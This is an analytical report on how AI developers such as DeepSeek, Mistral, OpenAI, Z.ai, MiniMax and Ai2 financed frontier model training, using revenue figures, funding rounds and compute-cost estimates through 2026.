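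Open weights limited how much Liang could have charged, because other companies can also sell access to DeepSeek's models. They run the models less efficiently, and Liang argued that they cannot make a profit at six times DeepSeek's cost. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its cost, though, a rival whose costs were twenty times as high could undercut it. A developer that publishes its models can therefore still earn a good margin if it runs them much more cheaply than anyone else does.

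### Revenue in 2026

DeepSeek's sales grew quickly after it released V4 in April 2026. News reports mostly give annualised revenue, which is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve. Sacra puts this at $12 million at the end of 2025. By July it was between $400 million and $500 million, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元*. The July figure is compatible with the $70.7 million for January to July if about half of that money came in July.

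DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August. A million tokens of output from V4-Flash, its smaller model, rose 350% to 9 yuan at busy hours and cost half that at quiet hours, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The same amount of output from V4 Pro went from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy hours and $1.98 at quiet hours, still far below the $25 charged for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Unless its expenses had risen steeply, DeepSeek was now recovering the cost of its servers in much less than ten months. The rule that Liang had described in May as an expression of the company's values lasted less than three more months. By Liang's own reasoning, the higher margin gave other companies more room to sell DeepSeek's models at a profit.

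By September annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported. Liang told investors that the price rise had not driven customers away, broadly as he had predicted. But revenue only doubled while most prices more than doubled, so some customers may have used less or moved their work to off-peak hours.

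DeepSeek's revenue is small next to that of the American leaders. In August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was $40 billion and Anthropic's more than $65 billion. Two Chinese rivals, Z.ai with $1.8 billion and MiniMax with $800 million, were in DeepSeek's range. Nearly all of DeepSeek's income comes from the API, and the chatbot is still free and has no advertisements. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that the company uses more than 70% of its compute to train new models. Liang said in May that a few people looked after the API, with no salespeople or customer service.

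| Release | Revenue around that time | Users | Who was paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | No reliable figure; API sales at low prices | API customers and a website, no app | Liang |
| R1, January 2025 | About $7 million for the whole of 2025 | Free app, with millions of users within weeks | Liang |
| V3.2, December 2025 | $12 million annualised | Free app and API customers | Liang |
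| V4, April 2026 | $400–500 million annualised by July | Free app and a fast-growing API business | Liang, joined by investors from June |

DeepSeek's spending grew much more than its sales. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that the company spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment in the first seven months of 2026. It had spent 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. Revenue over the seven months was 475 million yuan, about 4% of spending in that period.

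The net loss for the same months was only 715 million yuan, less than the loss for 2025. The smaller loss mostly reflects accounting rather than progress towards profit. A company that buys a chip spreads the price over the years in which it expects to use it, so most of what DeepSeek spent in 2026 had not yet been counted as a cost. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how much cash the company needed.

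The accounts show a gross margin of 82.9% on the API and 44.6% for the company as a whole. If the difference is the expense of running the chatbot, free users cost DeepSeek about 180 million yuan ($27 million) in seven months, more than a third of its revenue.

### Two funding rounds

DeepSeek closed its first funding round in mid-June 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion according to The Information, which called it the largest first fundraising by any Chinese start-up. The round valued the company at more than $50 billion.

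Much of that money was still Liang's. 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026) reports that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with an affiliated fund, about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and two venture firms paid about 3 billion each. Two smaller investors and a state fund for the AI industry supplied the rest.

The terms protected Liang's control of DeepSeek. Every outside investor except the state fund had to invest through a partnership that he manages, and so has no votes in the company. In return, the investors see financial information early and may get priority in later funding rounds. Liang told them in May that he had picked those whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's, because not everyone wanted the company to succeed.

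DeepSeek began a second round almost at once. In July it was seeking another 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion ($74 billion), about 148 times its annualised revenue. The terms were looser, allowing investors to hold shares directly, and DeepSeek wanted dollars from abroad, particularly from the Middle East. Then the transcript of the May talk spread online. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company had told its backers of a pause. ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly furious and also put off plans for a listing.

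After a short pause, DeepSeek was negotiating with old and new investors by late August, and it completed the round in October. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a total of $15 billion, nearly twice the original target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports almost $16 billion and lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Across the two rounds, DeepSeek raised more than $22 billion in about five months.

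It also prepared to go public. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that the company had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese investment bank, to prepare a share sale on Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. People familiar with the plan had said in July that DeepSeek hoped to file in 2026 and list in 2027. By the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek no longer refused to raise money or to list. But it had not reorganised around selling products, and Liang told investors in September that increasing revenue was not a priority.

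### Why Liang changed his mind

Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that the trigger for the fundraising was Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and described as able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The timing fits, since DeepSeek began to raise money that month. Liang would also have seen from Mythos what American companies could do with far more compute than he had. He told investors that every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals came from compute, and that he would gladly spend the whole sum on chips within six months if he could find enough.

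Liang's second reason, he told the investors, was to keep staff. He said a stable team was the one interest on which DeepSeek could not compromise, and losing people was its greatest risk. The funding round had largely removed that risk, he said, because long-serving employees now held valuable options. A rich founder can pay high salaries without outside help, but options are hard to value in a company that has never had outside investors. An outside investment puts a price on them, and a stock-market listing lets employees sell.

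The remedy only partly worked. In September, three months after the first round closed, 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers. The company had about 300 employees and had just announced plans to recruit 150 more.

An investor asked in May whether DeepSeek could model itself on Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. Liang replied, in Momentum Works' translation, that Bell Labs explicitly did not need to commercialise, "whereas we explicitly do". He said that DeepSeek was a company and had to survive, that the government would not give it "a single cent", and that it might one day have to live off its business customers. If technical progress stopped, he added, DeepSeek could sell API access full-time, which would be enough to support a listed company.

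Liang seems to concede here that a developer eventually needs revenue to stay near the frontier. But he was speaking to people who wanted a return on their money, and he also told them that a full turn to commerce was still very far off. His remark about the government soon stopped being true, because the round that closed the following month included almost 1 billion yuan from the state fund.

### Whether the self-funded model failed

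The case for failure begins with DeepSeek's lag, which grew from at most about four months with R1 to about eight with V3.2 and V4 Pro. Liang was the company's only source of capital while it built all three models. Rivals were recruiting its researchers. In early 2025, when it had the world's attention, it turned down eager investors. Its infrastructure budget that year was about $180 million, while OpenAI was spending billions on compute. A year later, Liang accepted outside investment.

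On the other reading, relying on Liang's money worked until the scale of the competition changed. Liang had not run out of money. The 20 billion yuan he put into the first round would have covered DeepSeek's 2025 loss 21 times, but only about 13 months of infrastructure spending at the 2026 pace. The terms of the round also support this reading. Investors do not normally put in billions without votes to rescue a failing company, and Liang's money had paid for almost everything they were buying into.

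The second reading better fits how DeepSeek reached the frontier. R1 showed that a developer could get close without commercial revenue, at least at the prices of early 2025. But the phrase "until the scale changed" overstates how well self-funding worked for staying there, because DeepSeek was already falling behind in 2025, before its own spending jumped. The scale at the frontier had grown first, and the founder's money did not keep up.

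More money in 2025 would have helped DeepSeek only if it could have spent it on chips, and American export controls limited what it could buy. Liang complained about this in May 2026, saying that spending even 20 billion yuan within the year would be a triumph for his purchasing department. But the company spent 11 billion yuan in the seven months to July, nine times what it spent in all of 2025, so a shortage of chips cannot have been the only limit. Most of the chips it held in May had arrived within the previous two months. DeepSeek must therefore have trained V4 largely on older chips, and no model released by then shows what it can build with the investors' money.

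That money is still capital, not revenue. Investors who paid 148 times annual sales were betting on the future, as Liang had, and the first $7.4 billion arrived before DeepSeek had much of a business. But revenue has begun to matter for raising capital. The second round closed after sales had doubled in a few months, and a company that wants to list has to show the public a business that can grow. Liang estimated in May that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. DeepSeek reached that rate in September, but by then it was spending on infrastructure at a rate of almost $3 billion a year.

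## Mistral and other developers financed ahead of sales

DeepSeek could do without sales because its founder was rich and in no hurry to get his money back. Most other developers that built strong models before they had many customers relied on venture capital. Venture investors expect customers to pay eventually, so these developers are a weaker test of the revenue claim than a laboratory that never intends to sell.

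### No revenue and no prospect of revenue

Suppose an investor buys a share s of a start-up that will succeed with probability p and will then be worth V. The share is worth about

s × p × V

today, before any allowance for the years of waiting or for later issues of shares, which shrink s. If investors value a start-up at $2 billion and expect nine out of ten such companies to end up worthless, they break even when the tenth reaches $20 billion. V depends on the profits that people expect, so a company with no sales can raise hundreds of millions if its market might be enormous. For a laboratory that has promised never to sell anything, V is zero, and no venture investor will fund it however good its researchers are.

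The prospect of revenue can be very vague. In May 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it would. He said OpenAI had promised its investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Two months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

### Mistral before it had anything to sell

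Arthur Mensch, from Google's DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. In June they raised €105 million ($113 million). Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* that this was the largest seed round, or first sale of shares, on record in Europe. Mistral had 12 people and no product, and its employees had started work only days before, so investors had little to judge besides the founders' reputation. According to Bloomberg's *France’s Mistral AI Raises $113 Million in Big EU Startup Debut* (2023), the American venture firm Lightspeed led the round, and OpenAI had by then raised more than $10 billion, about ninety times as much.

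Mistral planned to release its first models in early 2024 but had Mistral 7B ready in September 2023. It trained the model on a cluster from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, with help from Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer in the European Union's public computing programme. Mistral did not publish the size of the run, but its €105 million seed round gives a rough upper limit on the cost. It released Mixtral 8x7B in December, in the same week that it announced its next round, so the seed money must have paid for both models, the salaries and all the experiments, apart from any free time on Leonardo. Altman has put the cost of training GPT-4 alone at more than $100 million.

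Both models were open-weight, so Mistral received no payments for them and had few records of their use. But the downloads helped it look like a company with a market. When Mensch announced a €385 million round in December 2023, he named the "massive adoption" of Mistral 7B among the company's successes, according to Orrick's *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023), a notice from the law firm that advised Mistral. The American firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) reported that the round valued Mistral at nearly $2 billion and brought the total raised to almost €500 million in eight months.

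### Mistral's turn to paying customers

Mistral launched a commercial platform alongside the December round. Customers could pay per token for Mixtral or for a stronger model, Mistral Medium, whose parameters the company kept private. It also kept the parameters of Mistral Large private when it released that model in February 2024. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that Mistral Large had cost less than €20 million, about $22 million, to train. At the chip speed and price used in the earlier training cost estimate, $22 million would buy about 10²⁵ operations, around half of what outside estimates give for GPT-4, which was almost a year old by then.

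In June 2024 Mistral raised another €600 million. The French newsletter cafetech, in *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech*, reports that this was €468 million of equity and €132 million of debt, at a valuation of €5.8 billion. Early in 2025 Mistral's annualised revenue was only $20 million, according to Sharecast (2026), so the 2024 investors had valued the company at about 300 times a revenue it had probably not yet reached.

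Mistral's annualised revenue then rose twentyfold in a year, to above $400 million by February 2026. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* summarises a Financial Times report from the middle of that rise, which said that annual sales had probably passed $100 million and that revenue had tripled since early 2025. These figures do not quite fit, since three times the early 2025 figure of $20 million is $60 million. The $100 million may include contracts that Mistral had signed but not yet fulfilled.

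Mistral sells mainly to organisations that want to run AI on their own servers, or at least beyond the reach of US government decisions. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Airbus, HSBC and ASML among more than 125 large corporate customers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, is also a shareholder and led a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

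A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion ($24 billion). Orrick (2026) calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. Samsung led the round. Another lead investor was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 (Calcalist, *Mistral raises $3.5 billion at $24 billion valuation*). He also argued that Europe needs its own AI provider. A public fund that agrees with him may accept a lower return than a venture firm would, so some of this capital depends on politics as well as on expected sales.

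Investors who bought into Mistral in December 2023 now have about eight times their money on paper. The company's value has risen twelvefold since then, but later rounds issued new shares worth about 8%, 15% and 14% of the company, which reduced the earlier investors' stakes to two-thirds of their original percentage.

Mistral's models have done less well. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* describes the company in 2026 as clearly outpaced in the race for the best language models, and suggests that it may find its market elsewhere. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributes its lag to a shortage of computing power and funding. Mistral's own announcement of the €3 billion round argues that building the most powerful model was a concern of the first wave of generative AI, and that customers now care more about control.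 This change of emphasis probably reflects Mistral's weaker position in the race, though the company also promised to spend part of the money on compute for training.

Mistral was within about a year of the frontier when it had no revenue, and it fell further behind while its revenue grew twentyfold. Its sales of $400 million a year may have been too small to keep it close, since OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 were more than a hundred times as large.

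### OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. It forecast revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million, according to internal documents that Fortune reported on in January 2023. It expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff. It expected sales to cover about a twentieth of expenses, the same share as at DeepSeek in 2025.

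The rest came from investors, above all Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to press reports, about $2 billion more before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI spent much of this on Microsoft's cloud service, so the investment cost Microsoft less than its face value. Microsoft also obtained a licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's previous large model, which it could build into its products. It had a clearer idea of where the return might come from than Altman had in 2019.

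GPT-4 is the best evidence in this group against the claim that revenue must come first. Mistral and DeepSeek could learn from models that already existed, but in August 2022 no company was selling a model as good as GPT-4 for OpenAI to copy.

GPT-4 is weaker evidence that a developer can do without users than that it can do without revenue. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, to tens of thousands of developers, and had used those customers' prompts to teach earlier models to follow instructions. It then spent more than six months on GPT-4's post-training and testing before releasing the model in March 2023, and says it drew on lessons from ChatGPT. Users therefore contributed to the released version of GPT-4, though their payments had covered hardly any of its cost.

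### xAI and Moonshot

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. It trained Grok 3 at a data centre it built in Memphis, which started with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, those chips alone would have cost $3 billion. Press reports in late 2024 put xAI's annualised revenue at about $100 million, a thirtieth of that amount. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was close to the best public models of the time.

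Sales clearly did not fund Grok 3, but xAI had always been able to reach customers through X, the social network that Musk also owned. It offered Grok there and could train on users' posts. Investors were also betting on Musk. In late 2024 they valued xAI at about $50 billion, some 500 times its annualised revenue, which few other founders could have persuaded them to do.

Moonshot, a Beijing company also founded in 2023, raised more than $1 billion in February 2024, when its chatbot Kimi was about four months old. Alibaba supplied most of the money, about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Like Microsoft, Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it could expect Moonshot to spend some of the investment renting its chips. Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its costs customers cover. Its best-known open-weight model, Kimi K2, came out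 in July 2025, after tens of millions of people had used the chatbot, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer can build such a model without users.

### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, called Zhipu until 2025 and legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, began in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. It mostly installs models on customers' own machines. MiniMax, which started work in 2022, earns most of its money from consumer apps.

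The 2025 figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most figures for earlier years come from the listing documents.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: revenue (million yuan) | 57 | 125 | 312 | 724 |
| Z.ai: gross profit | 31 | 80 | 176 | 297 |
| Z.ai: research and development | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 3,180 |
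| MiniMax: revenue ($ million) | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| MiniMax: gross profit | 0 | −0.9 | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| MiniMax: research and development | 10.6 | 70.0 | 189.0 | 180.3 (to September) |

Only gross profit, the revenue left after the cost of serving customers, can help pay for research. At Z.ai it equalled 37% of research spending in 2022, 15% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. At MiniMax it equalled 2% in 2024. Both companies' sales grew quickly, but Z.ai's research costs at first grew faster as the companies took on larger models.

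Even these percentages overstate what customers contributed, because finding customers also costs money. Z.ai spent 387 million yuan on selling and marketing in 2024, more than twice its gross profit. Selling therefore lost the company 212 million yuan that year before any research costs, money it could otherwise have spent on its models.

Companies accept such losses to win future sales, and Z.ai's later results suggest that this strategy is working. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that Z.ai's revenue was 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. That was 45% of the 2.1 billion yuan it spent on research and development, up from 23% in 2025. The annualised figure of $1.8 billion for August 2026 would mean that Z.ai earned about as much in one month as in the whole first half. Demand did exceed its computing capacity in early 2026,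 and it raised its API prices by 83% in a few months, but the next accounts will need to confirm such a large jump.

MiniMax reported a net loss of $1.87 billion for 2025 on revenue of $79 million. Most of the loss arose because accounting rules treat early investors' shares, which carried special rights, as a debt. When the company's value rises, so does the debt, and the increase counts as a loss although no money leaves the company. Without this and some smaller items, MiniMax lost $251 million, slightly more than the $244 million of 2024.

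Investors covered the shortfall at both companies. Z.ai raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds before its listing, and MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion in seven. Investors valued MiniMax at $550 million in the spring of 2022, a year before it signed its first API customer. It trained four generations of text models that year with no revenue, though these early models were far from the frontier.

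Z.ai and MiniMax passed part of the risk to the public by listing their shares. Z.ai raised HK$4.3 billion (about $550 million). *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reported that MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million after costs and planned to spend around 90% of it on research and development. The Reuters columnist Robyn Mak thought the odds were heavily against people who bought shares. By June 2026 Z.ai was already planning to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, Caixin Global (2026) reported. That sum is almost five times what Z.ai spent on research in 2025.

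Neither company's customers were an obvious source of training data for its best models. Z.ai earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installations on customers' own machines, and the records of such use normally stay with the customer. MiniMax had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but about 20 million of them used Talkie and its Chinese version, apps in which people chat with invented characters. MiniMax says in its prospectus that user feedback is valuable for improving its products, but these conversations seem unlikely to have helped much in training M2, the model for programming and office tasks that it released in October 2025.

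### The price of a dollar of sales

A start-up's first investors have no sales to go on, but later ones do. The amount K that a company raises in a round is

K = s × m × R

where s is the share of the company it sells, R its annual revenue and m the valuation as a multiple of revenue. In Mistral's round of September 2026, s was about one-seventh. With a valuation of $24 billion and the $1 billion of revenue that Mistral expected by December, m was 24, which gives $3.4 billion.

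Calcalist reports valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. These are about 21 and 15 times their August 2026 revenue of $40 billion and more than $65 billion, respectively. Investors were therefore paying as much for a dollar of Mistral's sales as for a dollar of OpenAI's. But if OpenAI had sold one-seventh of itself, it would have raised about $120 billion, some 35 times as much as Mistral, because its revenue was 40 times Mistral's.

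Investors often value smaller companies at higher multiples of revenue because they expect faster growth. At their listings, Z.ai was valued at about 65 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax at about 82 times. DeepSeek sought 148 times its annualised revenue in July 2026, and Mistral received about 300 times in 2024. A high multiple can make up for low sales for a while, but Mistral's fell by more than 90% between 2024 and 2026, and the company could raise more money each time only because its revenue grew. For a developer that relies on private investors, revenue matters long before it covers any costs because it increasingly determines how much capital the developer can raise.

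### Which cases refute the revenue claim

The table shows each developer's position when it trained the model. The figures for OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot come from press reports and are approximate.

| Developer and model | Revenue in the year of training | Capital raised by then | Users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (trained by August 2022) | Under $30 million | About $3 billion | Developers using GPT-3; no ChatGPT |
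| Mistral, Mistral 7B (September 2023) | None | €105 million | None |
| Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | None before release | €105 million, with €385 million announced that week | People who had downloaded Mistral 7B |
| xAI, Grok 3 (February 2025) | About $100 million, annualised | About $12 billion | Users of X |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Not published | More than $1 billion | Tens of millions on the Kimi chatbot |
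| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 724 million yuan ($100 million) | More than 8.3 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) before listing | More than 8,000 institutions |
| MiniMax, M2 (October 2025) | $79 million | $1.56 billion | 27.6 million a month, mostly on Talkie |

GPT-4 shows that a developer can reach the frontier without substantial revenue. OpenAI had $30 million in revenue, but that would not have paid for a tenth of that year's computing and data. Mistral is a clearer example because it had no revenue, but it shows only that a developer could get to within about a year of the frontier in 2023, when doing so still cost less than €105 million.

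The other four companies already had products on the market, so they are not evidence that a developer can do without sales. But the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show that customers paid for almost none of the research, and the reported figures for xAI suggest the same. Investors funded the research at all three and expected to recover the money from later customers. Moonshot's position is probably similar, but no accounts are available to confirm this.

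All six companies could offer investors a share of future profits, which a foundation or public laboratory that gives its models away cannot do. Microsoft's $3 billion and Mistral's €105 million are therefore not evidence that such an organization could raise comparable sums.

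## OLMo and other models paid for by grants and public compute

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a charity with no future profits to share, and its record is the closest available test of what a developer can do if it never intends to sell its models.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014 and funded it through his company, Vulcan. His estate took over after his death. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, the main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. The fund also supports bioscience and environmental work. If it spent 5% of its money a year, roughly the legal minimum for most private American foundations, it would have about $155 million for all its fields. OpenAI plans to spend $3.1 billion on compute about every 23 days in 2026.

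### The OLMo line

Ai2 released the first OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. OLMo 2 followed in November at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a 32-billion version came out in March 2025. The technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), attributes OLMo 2's improvement to steadier infrastructure, changes in architecture, better data late in training and newer post-training methods.

Ai2, which by then spelled the name "Olmo", released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It kept training the larger model and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1.

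The language models that followed were smaller. Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, has 7 billion parameters and replaces some of the usual attention layers, which look back over earlier text, with recurrent layers that keep a running summary of it. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, described in *Introducing Olmicro*. Training the largest took about a week on 128 chips. Ai2 announced no larger successor to Olmo 3 in its news from August to November 2026, but it may be preparing one, because in October it released new training software for large mixture-of-experts models, the design that DeepSeek uses.

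### How Ai2 built Olmo 3

Ai2 could not afford to test its ideas on large models, so its researchers developed the training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Many of the data experiments used models of at most 1 billion parameters and no more than 100 billion tokens.

A model that small gets most mathematics and programming questions wrong whatever data it learns from, so its scores cannot show which data is better. The team therefore measured how probable the model found the correct answer:

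bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

A lower figure is better. A model that cannot yet produce the right answer may still find it less surprising after training on one mixture of data than on another, and the team could choose the mixture on that basis. The method saved a great deal of compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out the corrections, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs roughly

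C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. The largest of these experiments took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the pretraining of the 32-billion model took about 1,800 times as many.

Pretraining ran on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for nine and a half days, then on 1,024 for another 35. The data came from web pages, code and scientific papers that Ai2 had converted from PDF files. Ai2 stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, a little short of one full pass through the data. At the speed the team reports for each chip, training should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. It took about 980,000, so crashes, restarts and other engineering problems took up about a fifth of the time.

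Ai2 then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. It did this twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models. Training on another 100 billion tokens, many of them from long documents, extended the length of text the model could handle to about 65,000 tokens. These two stages took two and a half days.

Post-training took nine days and involved more trial and error. Ai2 first trained the model to imitate written examples, including long chains of reasoning. It trained four versions at the same time, each on 256 chips and with a different learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was about five days of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general conversation. The team lost at least one of those days to unstable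 machines.

### What the $2.75 million leaves out

The whole process, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. That is 1.38 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues include restarts, evaluations and repeated post-training runs, which developers often leave out, but they note that the figure excludes the cost of developing the recipe.

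The $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3 excludes the research that produced the recipe. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of the compute in a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, the $2.75 million would be the remaining 18% of a total of about $15 million. The 82% share is plausible because it lies between the shares that Epoch AI found for Z.ai and MiniMax.

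The figure also excludes salaries. The Olmo 3 report lists 30 core contributors, and a year's pay for them would exceed the cost of the run if they earned more than about $92,000 each. Olmo 3.1 needed another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which adds about $230,000.

Even $15 million is small for a model that took a year's work. Mistral's chief executive put the final run of Mistral Large alone at up to $22 million. Olmo 3 was limited mainly by the size of its own final run, which used about 10²⁴ operations, around a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. No frontier developer had trained its best model on so little compute since 2022.

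### A third of the cost of Qwen

Ai2 said that OLMo 2 32B cost a third as much to train as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. It did not explain how it calculated this, but the ratio matches the amount of training data. OLMo 2 was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5. Both models have about 32 billion parameters, so training on a third of the tokens takes about a third of the operations.

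Alibaba has not published which chips it used or what it paid for them, but Ai2's cost can be estimated. Ai2 used a Google cluster of 1,280 H100 chips, each of which processed a little over 1,800 tokens a second. At that speed, 6 trillion tokens take about 930,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at $2 an hour. The true cost was higher because the run did not go at full speed throughout. Google's engineers helped Ai2 find slow machines and arrange the work across the network, and Ai2 raised throughput by 30% by changing how it saved copies of the model.

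Alibaba's extra tokens also gave Qwen 2.5 abilities that Ai2's comparison leaves out. Qwen 2.5 could handle much longer documents than OLMo 2 and supported many more languages. It also came out six months earlier, so Ai2 could use whatever the field had learned in the meantime, including data that other groups had published and the outputs of stronger models.

The claim is still evidence of skill, and Ai2 has repeated the result at other sizes. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, and the largest Olmicro model roughly matches Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B after training on less than half as much text. But reaching the level of a mid-sized Alibaba model at a third of the cost does not show that Ai2 could build a more capable one, because each further gain usually takes a multiple of the compute.

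### The award from the NSF and Nvidia

In August 2025 Ai2 won $152 million to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia provided $77 million and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) provided the rest. Four universities share the work. The cloud company Cirrascale runs the first computers, which use Nvidia's B300 chips and came online in May 2026.

The award averages about $30 million a year over five years, a sixth of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in 2025. If Ai2 spent all of that on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 1,700 continuously, compared with the 1,024 it used for Olmo 3. If it spent a year's money on a single training run, it could afford about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 70% of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Newer chips do somewhat more computation per dollar, but the award also has to pay for staff and experiments.

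Like Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI, Nvidia's share probably cost the company less than its face value, because Nvidia makes the chips. Unlike Microsoft, Nvidia receives no licence or shares, but a healthy supply of open models gives more people a reason to buy its hardware.

### Ai2's change of direction in 2026

Ali Farhadi, who had run Ai2 since July 2023, resigned in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the chair of the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep pace with those companies. Farhadi went to Microsoft, and much of the core Olmo team followed.

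People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology would stop giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and would consider individual proposals instead. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Both accounts may be accurate, since the fund could support the same mission while paying for less model building, its most expensive part. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

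In May, Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 who became its interim chief executive, set out a plan for longer-term research, open models and applied work in science, robotics and the environment, GeekWire reported. Ai2's publicity has since moved in that direction. The lead items in its *Newsletter archive* from June to November 2026 cover robots, object motion, cancer research, climate models, two open releases and a partnership with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Iz Beltagy, Olmo's new research lead, said in May that the team still planned to scale up pretraining.

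Ai2 still had money, but its backers decided that being near the frontier was not worth the price. Advocates of the revenue claim predict this difficulty for any developer without customers.

### BLOOM and Falcon

Governments have more money than foundations, and some have paid for large models. France provided the computers for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters built by more than a thousand researchers in a collaboration called BigScience. They trained it between March and July 2022 on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The run used just over a million chip-hours from a compute grant worth about €3 million.

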